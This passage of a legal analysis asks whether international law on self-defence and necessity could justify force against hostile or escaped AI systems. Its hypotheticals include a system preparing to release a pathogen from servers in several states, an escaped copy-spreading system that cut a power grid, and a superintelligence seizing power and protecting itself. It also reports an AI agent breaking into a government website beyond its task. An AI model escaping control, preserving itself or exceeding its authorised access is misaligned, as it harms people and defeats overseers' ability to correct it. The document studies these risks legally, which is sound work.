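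| The AI system is | The attacker is | Where self-defence could allow force |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon | The state, group or person using it | On the territory of the state using it, or where a private user is, if the host state will not or cannot stop that user |
| A non-state actor | The system | In any state where the system runs, if that state will not or cannot stop it |
| A hazard | Nobody | Nowhere |

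The table assumes that the harm is grave enough and has occurred or is imminent, and that a non-state actor can commit an armed attack. Treating the system as a non-state actor exposes the most countries to force. If a state attacks with a system that runs on rented computers in a third country, the victim may respond against the attacking state, but it needs a separate justification for bombing the computers. If the system itself is the attacker, bombing those computers is a response against the attacker, even if the third country had no part in building the system.

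### The system as a weapon

Existing law is easiest to apply to the first description, even when no human picks the target. In 2024 a swarm of ten autonomous drones came down on a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes a Ukrainian drone maker who said that AI had identified the targets. The drones are still an easy case under Article 51, because somebody launched them at an area and expected everyone in it to die. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and is not ready for this kind of killing, and he may be right about holding individuals to account.

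National law supports the same conclusion. Deborah DeMott, a leading American authority on agency law, regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik 2026) endorses this view and concludes that a tool's capacity to operate independently is legally irrelevant. OpenAI used similar language about its agent's intrusion into the Australian government website. According to EJIL: Talk!, the company called it "misaligned model activity", as one might describe a product defect.

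Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, agrees in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) that the ordinary rules on attribution cover such tools, even if a system goes beyond its intended protocols. He also points out that the rule on bodies exercising governmental authority covers any "entity", which need not be a legal person. The drafters probably had commissions and agencies in mind rather than software, but the point helps a victim, who can hold the state responsible without first proving that the machine is a legal person.

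Calling the hostile system a weapon does not identify an attacker, because nobody is using it. A claimant could name the last company that deployed it as the attacker, but that company did not attack anyone by losing control of its product. The claimant therefore has to argue that the system itself is the attacker.

### The case for a machine attacker

The text of Article 51 does not rule out an AI attacker, since it does not say who the attacker must be, and many states already accept that an armed group can be one. A claimant can then argue that an AI system is more like an armed group than a flood. A flood may flow around a barrier, but it does not change course because engineers are planning to build one. An armed group chooses targets, changes its methods when the defender blocks them, and continues until it succeeds or somebody stops it. An AI system can do all of these things. The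 agent that broke into the Australian portal, for example, did so after it had failed to get its data from another website.

Persistence also helps satisfy the necessity requirement, because a system preparing its next step poses a continuing danger, much as a terrorist group does between bombings.

In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) come closest to describing a machine as a belligerent. They distinguish a war in which a state uses a superintelligence from one that a superintelligence wages on its own behalf. They expect that such a system might use cyberwarfare, rigged elections, coups or direct military action to gain power over states and protect itself from future attack. They call direct military action by the system an "overt act of war" and treat the other methods as a cause of war if people detect them.

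Carayannis and Draper do not analyse Article 51, and they propose a peace treaty partly to make a pre-emptive strike on a state developing a superintelligence less likely. A claimant who cites them to show that machines can wage war should therefore expect the host state to cite the rest of their paper.

Another argument is that if courts and governments come to deal with AI agents directly in contracts and disputes, it may seem artificial to deny that an agent can attack. *Superintelligence and Law*, forthcoming in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, predicts that AI agents will become "de facto subjects of law" because they will make consequential decisions and act on them. But a forecast about how legal systems will change gives a government little to rely on in a dispute about present law.

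### The case against

AI systems have no legal personality under international law, which means they cannot hold rights or duties. Article 2(4) binds states, and no treaty or customary rule imposes duties on a machine. The category of legal persons can expand, however. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations could bring a claim over the killing of its mediator in Palestine, Count Folke Bernadotte, although the Charter did not expressly make the organisation a legal person. The Court reasoned that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike and that their nature depends on what the community needs. States could therefore give AI systems some legal status if they saw a need for it.

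Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths* that most national legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Companies are already legal persons, but they consist of human beings, and a court can ultimately trace their decisions to directors and shareholders. An AI system's behaviour may be opaque even to its creators, so legal personality could let people "hide behind synthetic fronts". In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause. If a driverless car had that status, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which would have no assets to pay damages.

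The same move would be possible after an attack. If a host state's military system hit another country's air traffic control, the state could say that the system had acted on its own, like a mutinous militia, and that the victim's dispute was with the software. Under the ordinary rules, the host state is responsible for its organs even when they disobey. Treating the system as the attacker would give the state a new defence, which would be undesirable.

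This danger is real, but it does not entirely rule out the second description. Treating an armed group as an attacker does not excuse a state that sent it, and lawyers could apply the same principle to machines by calling the system an attacker only when no state or person was using it. Even then, states and companies would gain a reason to claim that they had lost control. Chesterman's 2021 proposal would address this at an earlier stage by requiring states to ensure that every AI system remains traceable to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The rule would be hard to enforce against a system that copies itself, but an untraceable system would at least be evidence that somebody had breached it.

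A further objection is that "armed attack" has so far meant something people do. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists invasions, bombardments, blockades and the sending of "armed bands, groups, irregulars or mercenaries", all of which involve people organising violence. The states that extended self-defence to private groups after 2001 were thinking of al-Qaeda and, later, ISIS. Their acceptance of such groups as attackers is weak evidence that they would accept an AI system as one.

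### Whether an attacker needs legal personality

Armed groups show that the lack of legal personality is not a decisive objection. Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 imposes duties on "each Party" to a civil war, including the rebels, and provides that this does not affect the parties' legal status. A group can therefore have duties in war even if governments refuse to recognise it as anything more than a criminal gang.

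The logic of self-defence also does not seem to require the attacker to have legal personality. A state that bombs a terrorist camp abroad has to justify itself under Article 2(4) to the host state, but not to the terrorists, because that rule does not protect them. Lawyers who accept such strikes already accept that an attacker need not breach the ban on force, since the ban does not bind private groups.

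But an armed group is still made up of people. The law can address its commanders, prosecute them and require them to accept an enemy's surrender. None of this works with a machine, at least for now. Carayannis and Draper nonetheless suggest that researchers look into letting a young superintelligence sign their peace treaty as a gesture of goodwill. Its signature would have no legal effect unless states first gave the system the capacity to take on obligations. *Treaty-Following AI* more modestly proposes that states design AI agents to refuse instructions that would breach a chosen treaty. Such an agent would comply with the treaty in practice, but the treaty would bind only the state.

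According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Jon Truby, an international lawyer in Singapore, asks in *Time* how negotiations with an escaped superintelligence might work and who could legitimately speak for humanity. Such talks need not imply legal recognition, since governments negotiate with kidnappers without treating them as equals in law. Neither Truby's legal argument nor his proposals require the system to be an attacker under Article 51. His argument rests on due diligence, the prevention of cross-border harm and the protection of life, which are duties of states. He calls for a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for talking to the system.

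The better question is whether violence that no human directs can be an "attack" in the legal sense. Wild elephants sometimes cross from India into Nepal and kill people. They move with a purpose and without human direction, but Nepal does not treat the deaths as an armed attack. For individuals, German law explicitly distinguishes attacks by people from attacks by animals. It allows self-defence against an attack by a person, including an owner who sets a dog on somebody, because the dog is then a weapon. If the dog attacks by itself, the victim may still fight it off, but under a separate rule of necessity. One country's law does not make a rule for states, but it shows that a legal system can protect victims without recognising a non-human attacker.

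Under present law, an AI system that no one is using as a weapon is therefore more likely to count as a hazard than as an attacker. That could change quickly, as views on armed groups did after 11 September 2001. If an AI system killed thousands of people and its logs showed that it had planned to, governments might accept within days that a machine can be an attacker. A state that acted before such an event could not rely on other governments accepting this.

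### Intention found in a machine

The logs would matter because of the dispute over whether an armed attack requires intention. Milanovic requires a state's organs to have directed a hostile action. A machine that nobody controls cannot meet that condition as he states it, since no organ is involved. But for a private group, the relevant intention would presumably be that of its leaders, and a claimant could argue that the system's own planning is equivalent. Logs showing a plan would then be the claimant's best evidence that the catastrophe was more like an al-Qaeda attack than an accident like Chernobyl.

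International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that the opacity and autonomy of AI make mental states hard, and sometimes impossible, to determine. Investigators might instead infer intention from conduct, by checking whether the system had selected a target, acquired the means to harm it, hidden its preparations and tried another route when one failed. Lawyers already infer a government's intention from orders and troop movements, even though a government is not conscious. The comparison is limited, however, because a government's intention comes from the people who work in it.

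A threatening message would be poor evidence by itself. A language model can produce one because somebody asked it to write a thriller, and a third state could plant one to provoke a strike. Investigators should give more weight to steps that require resources or have no innocent explanation, such as an order for the genetic material of a dangerous virus.

Specific and hostile intent, in Buchan's terms, must also both be directed at a particular state. A system that aims to kill everyone has not singled one out, and the host state could support this objection by citing the International Court of Justice's doubts about the mines in the *Oil Platforms* case. A claimant can answer that whoever laid those mines did not know which ships would hit them, whereas a plan to kill everyone includes every state's population. That distinction seems fair, though the Court has never considered it.

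Some of the catastrophes people fear would involve no hostile intention. If a system covered farmland with power stations and people starved, it might be indifferent to them rather than hostile. A claimant could borrow Buchan's point that hostile intent may exist when harm is virtually certain, but would have to show that the system had predicted the deaths.

Johnston and most of the *Tallinn* experts do not require intention, so for them the claimant need not prove any of this. Their view works well for the military system that hit air traffic control, because a state deployed it and the state's responsibility does not depend on the software's objective.

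This argument works much less well for a machine that acts on nobody's behalf. If an attack needs neither a human author nor an intention, it is hard to say why a burst dam or a mutated virus is not an attack too. A claimant who relies on Johnston should therefore still collect evidence that the system planned the harm. The claimant does not need that evidence to prove fault, but without it little distinguishes the machine from a natural disaster.

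### The hostile system on several states' servers

To stop the system that is preparing to release a pathogen, the acting state's government can switch off the servers on its own soil without considering Article 51. Its domestic law will determine whether it needs a court order and whether it must compensate the servers' owners. Deciding when to act is harder. If the remaining copies could react by bringing the release forward, the government should try to get all the host states to shut down their servers at the same moment.

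If the servers are abroad, the acting state should first seek the consent of each host government. It should tell the government where the servers are, share its evidence and ask it to disconnect them. The host may also invite foreign technicians, or even foreign forces, to do the work. Consent must come from the government, because a server rental company cannot authorise another state to bomb its premises. Most governments would probably agree quickly, because the pathogen would threaten their people too.

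Self-defence becomes relevant only if the host state refuses to act or cannot act in time. The acting state would then have to describe the system as a non-state actor, because nobody is using it as a weapon. It would also have to show that the release is imminent and rely on the disputed "unwilling or unable" test.

Copies of the AI system on the acting state's own servers create another problem. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's barrier, the International Court of Justice held Article 51 irrelevant partly because the threat came from territory that Israel controlled. If the copies at home are directing the release, the host state could argue that the acting state faces a domestic emergency. The acting state should therefore shut down its own copies before it uses force abroad, or be able to explain why doing so would make the danger worse. After a shutdown, any remaining threat comes from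 outside, so the 2004 opinion is less of an obstacle.

Necessity depends on the physical means of attack as well as the location of the servers. Software cannot release a pathogen without a laboratory, automated equipment or people who may not know what they are handling. If the laboratory is in the acting state or a country willing to help, the police can close it, and bombing servers elsewhere may be unnecessary. If the laboratory is in the state that refuses, destroying the servers may not be enough, because a technician or a timer could still release a finished pathogen. A strike on the laboratory might also spread the pathogen, so it could be lawful only if the acting state had good reason to expect the pathogen to be destroyed.

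The host state's reasons for refusing also matter. If it doubts the evidence, the acting state should offer to let its experts examine the logs, as far as time allows. If it keeps the system running and protects the servers because the pathogen would hurt a rival, it has begun to use the system as a weapon. The acting state could then argue that the host state is the attacker, without having to argue that a machine can be one.

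## Who the victim is and who must ask for help

Even if an armed attack has been established, which states may respond depends on who the victim is. Article 51 refers to an attack "against a Member of the United Nations". The member that suffers the attack may defend itself without asking anyone, but other states may respond only if the victim asks for help. The feared AI catastrophe fits this rule badly because it would strike all 193 members at once, leaving no state outside the attack.

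### The declaration and the request

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice set two conditions for collective self-defence in addition to the ordinary ones. The victim must "form and declare the view" that it has suffered an armed attack (paragraph 195), and it must ask for help (paragraph 199). Customary law does not allow another state to act "on the basis of its own assessment of the situation". The Court found support for the second condition in the 1947 Rio Treaty, a defence pact between American states. The pact treats an armed attack on one party as an attack on all, but the others may take immediate measures only at the request of the state directly attacked.

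These conditions are meant to stop a powerful government from announcing that a small country is under attack, sending in its army and calling the operation a rescue. El Salvador told the Court in August 1984 that it had suffered an armed attack and had asked for American help. By then the United States had been supporting the contras for more than two years, and the judges thought the declaration and request had come far too late to justify what it had already done.

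Requiring a request does not prevent every abuse, because a state can cite a request that no legitimate government made. In February 2022 Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent states and, three days later, cited their requests for help when it invaded. James Green calls this justification spurious in *The nature of the request requirement for collective self-defence* (2023). In 1968 the Soviet Union said that Czechoslovakia had asked for the troops that occupied it, but the Czechoslovak government called their presence an "illegal occupation".

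Two dissenting judges thought the majority had been too formal (International Court of Justice, 1986). Robert Jennings agreed that the victim must really need help and want it, but thought it might sometimes be unrealistic to expect a formal declaration and request. Stephen Schwebel asked why a state facing covert subversion should not seek help "informally and quietly" (paragraph 191). He conceded that the duty to report to the Security Council was a serious answer, though not a sufficient one. He also thought the majority had treated El Salvador unfairly. In his view, the judges could have requested evidence if they doubted that El Salvador had asked for help earlier, and he believed its public statements supported its account.

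Jennings objected more fundamentally that the majority had come close to allowing "vicarious defence by champions", in which any state may fight for any victim that asks. In his view, the helper must also be defending itself to some extent. He meant this as an extra condition, so even a government that believes AI threatens its own survival would still have to show that there was a real victim that wanted its help. His is a minority view. According to *Ch.VII Action with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, part of a leading commentary on the Charter, lawyers generally accept that a state that has not been attacked may assist one that has.

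The International Court of Justice (2003) repeated the request requirement in the *Oil Platforms* case. The United States had complained of Iranian attacks on many countries' ships, but it had not claimed to be defending those countries, which would have required a request from them. It therefore had to prove an attack on itself (paragraph 51). The *Texaco Caribbean*, a tanker that hit a mine in August 1987, had American owners but did not fly the American flag, so the Court held that an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States (paragraph 64).

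In that judgment and again in 2005, the Court mentioned the request but not the declaration. Green, in *The ‘additional’ criteria for collective self-defence*, argues that only the request is a legal requirement. He found no claim of collective self-defence since 1945 that lacked a request, although he had not yet completed a full survey. Governments that opposed such claims often argued that the request was invalid. Formal declarations were rare, and Green found no case in which another state remarked that one was missing.

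His conclusion seems right, since a government that asks for help against an attack has already made clear that it believes there is one. According to the Charter commentary, the request must be clear and verifiable but need not be formal. An adviser should still recommend a written declaration, because it takes almost no effort and the Court has never withdrawn its 1986 statement.

### Kuwait and Iraq

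Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Kuwait's representative told the Security Council the same day that his country had been "subjected to attack", and Kuwait then asked for military help several times, including in a letter from its emir to President George H. W. Bush on 12 August. The United States and Britain both relied on these requests. Cuba, which opposed the operation, wrongly argued that nobody had made one. According to Green, neither side mentioned Kuwait's declaration that it had been attacked. The Council later authorised force, so lawyers disagree about whether the legal basis for the war was collective self-defence, the Council's authority or both.

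In June 2014 Iraq asked the "international community" for help against ISIS. A second letter, passed on in Alhakim's *Letter dated 20 September 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2014), repeated the request and welcomed commitments that 26 states had made at a conference in Paris. Three days later the United States (2014) relied on Iraq's request in the same letter that invoked the "unwilling or unable" test, and said that Iraq had asked it to lead strikes on ISIS bases in Syria. Britain also cited Iraq's request in its *Identical letters dated 25 November 2014* (United Kingdom, 2014). Iraq described mass executions and the persecution of minorities, but it never formally declared itself the victim of an armed attack. Green found that the states that came to its aid did not seem to think Iraq needed to.

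Syria objected that the request should have come from Syria, and Russia said that the strikes needed Syria's "unequivocal permission". Their objections show that a state asked to bomb servers abroad may need both a request from the victim and consent from the state where the servers are. The victim's request allows the helper to act on the victim's behalf, but only the host state can consent to force on its own territory. Without that consent, the helper still has to establish that there was an armed attack and, if the target is a private group, probably has to rely on the disputed "unwilling or unable" test.

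The attack was also obvious in both cases. Iraqi troops occupied Kuwait, and ISIS had captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. A state frightened by a foreign training run would be more like Jordan in 1958. Jordan asked Britain and the United States for help against a threat from the United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria, but did not call the threat an armed attack. Britain sent troops, relying on the appeal of a government that felt certain its independence was in danger. The Soviet Union replied that the request had come after the event and that the threat was an illusion. A request for help can show that a government is sincerely afraid, but it does not make the danger an armed attack.

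### If every state is a victim

A government that wanted to bomb the training run would probably not seek a request for help from another state. It would argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its own citizens along with everyone else's, so it was defending itself. But the same argument would give each of the 192 UN members other than the host state an individual claim to self-defense. The request requirement would never apply, and any of them could strike on its own judgment.

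The host state could reply that an armed attack must be directed at a particular state, as the Court's doubts about aim in *Oil Platforms* suggest. The law of state responsibility contains a similar idea. When an obligation protects a whole group of states, the International Law Commission explains, a breach generally injures a particular state only if it affects that state in a way that sets it apart from the rest. If a ship illegally dumps toxic waste on the high seas and the waste reaches one country's beaches, that country is "specially affected". Extinction would affect every country, so none would be specially affected.

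The claimant's answer is the same as for a machine that plans to kill everyone, which is that a danger to all states is also a danger to each of them. It would be perverse if a state could defend itself when it alone faced destruction but lost that right when every other state faced it too. Somebody who throws a grenade into a crowd attacks every person in it, and nobody in the crowd loses the right to self-defence because the others also have it. Germany invaded many countries between 1939 and 1941, and their number did not weaken any victim's claim.

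The number of victims should therefore not defeat a claim. The Commission recognises a narrow class of obligations whose breach injures every other party, even if all are equally affected. Its examples include disarmament treaties, under which each state's restraint depends on the restraint of the others. A treaty banning superintelligence could well belong to this class, and each party could then object to a breach as an injured state. The Commission's rules determine who may demand that the breach stop and who may claim reparation, but they do not give anyone a right to use force.

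The grenade comparison also holds only if somebody has thrown the grenade, and a claimant cannot prove this just by showing that everyone is in danger.

In the Rio Treaty, the American states agreed that an attack on one is an attack on all. This resembles the premise of Article XII in MIRI's draft agreement, that superintelligence anywhere threatens every party. But the Rio rule applies only to armed attacks. For aggression short of an armed attack, and for any other situation that might endanger the peace of the Americas, the parties agreed to meet immediately and decide together what to do. Schwebel thought an extraordinary build-up of weapons in Nicaragua could fall into this second category, as the Soviet missiles in Cuba had in 1962. A feared training run looks much more like a dangerous build-up than an invasion.

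Allowing each state to decide alone would also increase the risk of a mistaken strike. Suppose the training run is safe, 20 states could destroy the data centre, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real governments share intelligence and influence one another, so the true figure might be much lower. But the most alarmed government would in effect decide for everyone, however many others had seen the same evidence and chosen to wait. This is a good reason to prefer a collective decision.

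### Victims who do not want the strike

The host state's own population would die in the catastrophe too, so the acting state would be bombing a fellow victim. Because the host state has not asked for help, the acting state could claim only to be defending itself on the host state's territory. There is some precedent for this, because Syria was fighting ISIS when the American-led coalition began bombing the group there. But ISIS was an enemy of the Syrian government, whereas an AI laboratory is usually a business that the host government wants to keep.

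The host state could well treat the strike as an armed attack. Green quotes a 2008 letter in which Azerbaijan told the UN that if a third state sent troops uninvited, supposedly to help a victim, this would be "another armed attack" on the victim. A missile strike on a data centre has an obvious attacker, target and intention, so if it were grave enough, the host state would have little trouble meeting the legal requirements that the acting state struggles to meet. It could also ask its allies for help immediately. The first clearly lawful claim of self-defence might therefore be against the acting state.

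Other potential victims may deny that there is any danger. Suppose that 30 governments share the alarm, 100 say nothing and 62 publicly deny that they are under attack. The acting state could not claim to act on behalf of those 62. Their denial would not automatically defeat its claim of individual self-defence, because no state has a veto over another's self-defence, but it would be damaging evidence. The victim of a border raid often knows things that other governments do not, whereas every state faces the same risk from the training run. If the 62 governments have seen the acting state's evidence and found no attack, the acting state needs to explain what they missed.

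A strike may also harm the people it is supposed to save. The data centre might store hospital records for three neighbouring countries, or the host state might retaliate and draw those countries into a war. Kuwait could weigh the damage a war of liberation would do before asking for one, but the host state's neighbours would have no such choice. Some of them might reasonably prefer the company's 0.1% risk, or even the acting state's 10%, to a war between nuclear powers. The Articles on State Responsibility do not settle how self-defence affects a state's obligations to third countries, so the acting state should be prepared for claims from them even if it had a right to strike the host state.

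### Whether humanity can be the victim

Article 51 protects members of the United Nations, and humanity as a whole is not a member, although some advocates may prefer to call it the victim because that is a natural way to describe extinction. Humanity also has no government that could declare an attack or ask for help. If the acting state spoke for humanity, it would be answering its own request, which the Court's conditions exist to prevent. International law does use the idea of humanity as a victim elsewhere, most obviously in the term "crimes against humanity", but the usual response to those crimes is to prosecute the people who commit them.

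The nearest thing to a legal claim on behalf of humanity is an obligation *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the international community as a whole. The International Court of Justice introduced the idea in 1970 and gave the bans on aggression and genocide as examples. In its 2025 climate opinion, it also treated states' customary duties to protect the climate as obligations *erga omnes*. A duty to prevent a private project from killing everyone could plausibly be another, although no court has said so.

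Article 48 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows any state to invoke responsibility for the breach of such an obligation, even if the breach has not injured it. That state can demand that the wrongdoer stop, promise not to repeat the breach and make reparation to the victims. The Gambia brought a similar claim under the Genocide Convention in 2019, when it sued Myanmar for alleged genocide against the Rohingya. Myanmar objected that the Gambia had not been specially affected. The Court rejected the objection in 2022 because every party to the Convention has an interest in seeing the others comply with it.

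If the host state owed the whole international community a duty to regulate the company, any other state could invoke that duty without proving that it was a victim. A government that feared a training run could then demand safety tests or an end to the run, and could sue if a court had jurisdiction.

But Article 48 does not give uninjured states a right to use force. In the UN General Assembly text, Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures". The Commission deliberately left open whether these include countermeasures. Even if they do, Article 50 prohibits countermeasures that involve force.

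The more states that may enforce a rule, the more reason there is to limit what each may do. The law's most important duties are owed to everyone, so everyone may complain of a breach. If each complainant could also use force, any government could bomb any other that it accused of genocide or torture, and the accusation would often be a pretext. That risk justifies the weak remedies, though a claimant may find them odd for such important duties.

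### A request from the state that lost its power grid

The escaped system raises far fewer of these problems, because one identifiable state has lost its power grid and 400 people. That state can act in individual self-defence or ask another state for help in the ordinary way, as Kuwait and Iraq did. A foreign company's ownership of the grid would not make the company's home state the victim, by analogy with the *Texaco Caribbean*.

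Lawyers have not settled all the details of a valid request. Green (2024), in *The Manner and Form of a Collective Self-Defence Request*, examines whether an open-ended request is enough or whether it must name the states that may help. The timing and the authority of the person who signs it can also cause disputes. An adviser to the injured state can avoid most of these problems with a written request from the recognised government, sent before the operation begins. It should:

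- say what happened and why the government regards it as an armed attack;
- name the states that it wants to help;
- identify the machines concerned and the states where they are;
- say whether it is asking for technical help, remote deletion or physical force;
- reserve the right to withdraw the request.

The helping state should do only what the injured government has requested. A request for help disconnecting the machines, for example, does not cover bombing them. Foreign experts can also trace the system or help restore the grid at the government's request without relying on Article 51.

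Even if the victim state asked for help, the assisting state would still have to show that the power failure was an armed attack and that there was a legal basis for using force in each of the 12 states where copies of the AI are running.

The injured state might also decide not to ask for help. It may blame its own power company, or fear that bombs in 12 countries would do more harm than the system has done. Other states then cannot use force in collective self-defence over the 400 deaths. A government that fears for its own grid would have to claim individual self-defence and prove that an attack on it has begun or, if the law allows earlier action, is imminent. Logs showing the system testing passwords at that country's power stations would be relevant evidence. The deaths abroad would show what the system can do, but not that it will attack this country.

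## Using force against a danger that has no attacker

The plea of necessity seems to fit a feared AI catastrophe better than self-defence does, because it does not require an attacker, hostile intent or a request from a victim. It excuses a state that breaks a rule to save an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, whether that peril is an oil slick, a failing dam or a machine out of control. The International Law Commission regards the *Caroline* incident, the usual precedent for anticipatory self-defence, as a case of necessity. However, the law on force was very different at the time of the incident.

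### The conditions in Article 25

A state that pleads necessity must meet all the conditions in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility. The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in 1997 to a dispute over dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and argued that the project endangered its groundwater and Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that customary law recognises necessity, but only in exceptional cases, and rejected Hungary's plea.

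The acting state would easily show an essential interest. The Court accepted that Hungary's natural environment was one, so the survival of a population certainly is. Interests of the international community as a whole also count, so a government can rely on the survival of humanity here, though not under Article 51.

It is much harder to show that the feared training run is a grave and imminent peril. The Court said that "peril" implies risk, but that merely fearing a possible peril is not enough (paragraph 54). A distant danger can still be imminent if it is established that the distance does not make it any less "certain and inevitable". The Commission is slightly more lenient in its commentary. It acknowledges that experts often disagree about environmental dangers or the safety of large structures, and it allows some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly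 establishes the peril.

A claimant could argue that a 10% chance of extinction is itself the peril. This is a serious argument, since most people would say that a dam with a 10% chance of collapsing this spring puts the town below it in peril. But competent engineers can inspect a dam and will usually reach similar conclusions. The experts on the training run differ by a factor of 100, so it is hard to say that the evidence clearly establishes the higher figure. A court that found Hungary's fears too uncertain would probably find the acting state's fears too uncertain as well.

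The act must also be the only way to protect the interest. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient. Alternatives include working with other states or through international organisations. Hungary, for instance, could have protected Budapest's wells by regularly putting gravel into the river. The acting state could ask for an inspection, go to the Security Council or offer to pay the company to postpone the run. Even a price in the billions would not excuse a state that never made the offer.

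In addition, the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. According to the commentary, the interest that the acting state wants to protect must outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment, not just in that state's own opinion. Preventing a real catastrophe would outweigh almost anything else, and would benefit the host state's people too. But if the danger is not real, the acting state has bombed another country needlessly and perhaps started a war. The balance therefore depends largely on how well the acting state has proved the peril.

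Finally, a state cannot rely on a danger to which it has contributed substantially. The Court applied this rule against Hungary, which had helped to bring about the situation it complained of. The rule could be a problem for the states most able to strike. If the acting state has companies building competing AI, or sold the host state's company the chips for the training run, the host state will argue that the acting state helped to create the danger. Selling a few chips would probably be too minor a contribution, but subsidising a competing project for years might be substantial enough.

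Under Article 27, a state whose plea succeeds must resume complying with its obligation as soon as the danger has passed, and the article leaves open whether the state owes compensation for material loss. The International Law Commission's *1618th Meeting* (1980) records one member's view that compensating the innocent state was "indispensable". Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded.

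### Measures short of force

Necessity is most useful for measures that break international law without amounting to force. The usual alternative is a countermeasure, but a state can take one only against another state that has done something wrong, as Schaller (2017) explains in an article on cyber operations. Countermeasures also cannot involve force, under Article 50 in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

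The plea of necessity does not require a wrongdoer. In *The Plea of Necessity*, Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) recommend it as an often overlooked response to hostile cyber operations when the law on self-defence and countermeasures is uncertain or restrictive. An AI system's escape from a company is such a situation, because there may be no responsible state to pressure.

Suppose the acting state wants to delete the escaped system's copies from rented machines in the 12 states where it is running. Most of those states have done nothing wrong, so a countermeasure against them would be unlawful. The system has already killed 400 people, so the peril is much easier to prove than in the case of the training run. Deleting the copies would barely affect the host states' essential interests, as long as it left other customers' data alone. If a host government could not act in time, the plea of necessity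 might well excuse a deletion that would otherwise violate its sovereignty. If the government could disconnect the machines within an hour of a phone call, the plea would fail because deletion would not be the only way to avert the peril.

The plea of necessity might also cover corrupting the data for the feared training run, but the acting state would again have to prove the peril. According to the commentary, the plea covers only what is strictly necessary. If corrupting the data would have been enough, the state could not plead necessity for a missile strike.

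### Whether the plea can excuse force

Under Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state cannot plead necessity to excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no exception is allowed. If the whole ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter has this status, necessity can never excuse a use of force, however grave the danger.

The passage that the Court quoted in the Nicaragua case supports this view, because it describes the Charter's ban on force as a conspicuous example of a peremptory rule. Other lawyers think that only the ban on aggression, the most serious kind of unlawful force, is peremptory. They can point to the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary, which lists aggression among the accepted peremptory norms but does not list every use of force. The Commission (2022) again listed aggression in the annex to its conclusions on peremptory norms.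 Neither list is presented as complete, so the omission does not prove that the wider ban isn't peremptory.

Roberto Ago, the Italian lawyer who proposed the article on necessity to the Commission in 1980, thought that necessity could not excuse aggression, but asked whether it might excuse some limited incursions into foreign territory. His examples included pursuing an armed band across a border and neutralising a source of trouble that threatened to spread. In these cases the danger was grave and came from a state that should have dealt with it but would not or could not, and the intervention was brief and did no more than remove the danger. Someone who fears an AI system has a similar case in mind. The Commission left it to those who interpret the Charter to decide whether necessity could excuse such incursions.

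In its 2001 commentary, the Commission explains that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that the primary rules already regulate, and it gives the use of force as an important example. On this approach, a state that wants an exception for dangerous technology has to find it in the Charter's rules on force, which means Article 51 or Security Council authorization. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records that its experts could not agree on whether necessity can ever justify force.

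Even if only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory, a missile strike would be hard to excuse. The General Assembly's 1974 definition classes the bombardment of another state's territory as aggression and provides that no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify it. The Security Council may decide that an incident was not grave enough to qualify, so the attacking state could argue that one missile at an empty building falls below the threshold. That argument is weaker if the building is a data centre worth billions of dollars. A state whose agents quietly destroyed a few unattended machines would have a better case, though still not a strong one.

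States have rarely pleaded necessity to excuse the use of force since 1945. Belgium relied on necessity when it sent troops to the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council did not discuss the plea as such. In 1999 Belgium argued before the International Court of Justice that necessity could also excuse NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The Court later found that it had no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the argument.

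### A tanker, a satellite and a reactor

The best precedent for bombing a hazard is the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*. On 18 March 1967 this Liberian tanker, carrying about 119,000 tons of crude oil, ran onto rocks between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, outside British territorial waters. Attempts to refloat the ship failed, and oil was coming ashore despite the use of detergents. After everyone had left the ship, British aircraft bombed it for three days from 28 March to burn the remaining oil.

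Britain gave no legal justification for bombing the wrecked tanker Torrey Canyon in 1967. It stressed the extreme danger and said that it had decided to bomb only after everything else had failed. No state protested, not even Liberia, whose flag the ship flew. The lack of protest suggests that governments will tolerate destructive action against a hazard if everyone can see the danger and the target is an abandoned wreck. But it is doubtful that the bombing was force "against" any state in the sense of Article 2(4). The International Law Commission cites the case in support of necessity in general, but the case does not show that necessity can excuse bombing another country's territory.

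In 1969 governments adopted a treaty on intervention on the high seas after accidents that threaten oil pollution, rather than leave such cases to the doctrine of necessity. A coastal state may take proportionate measures against a grave and imminent danger to its coast. Except in cases of extreme urgency, it must first consult the ship's flag state, and it may ask independent experts for advice. It must try to avoid any risk to human life, and it owes compensation if it goes further than reasonably necessary. The treaty excludes warships and applies only on the high seas, so the right it gives states to destroy a dangerous object does not extend to one another's territory.

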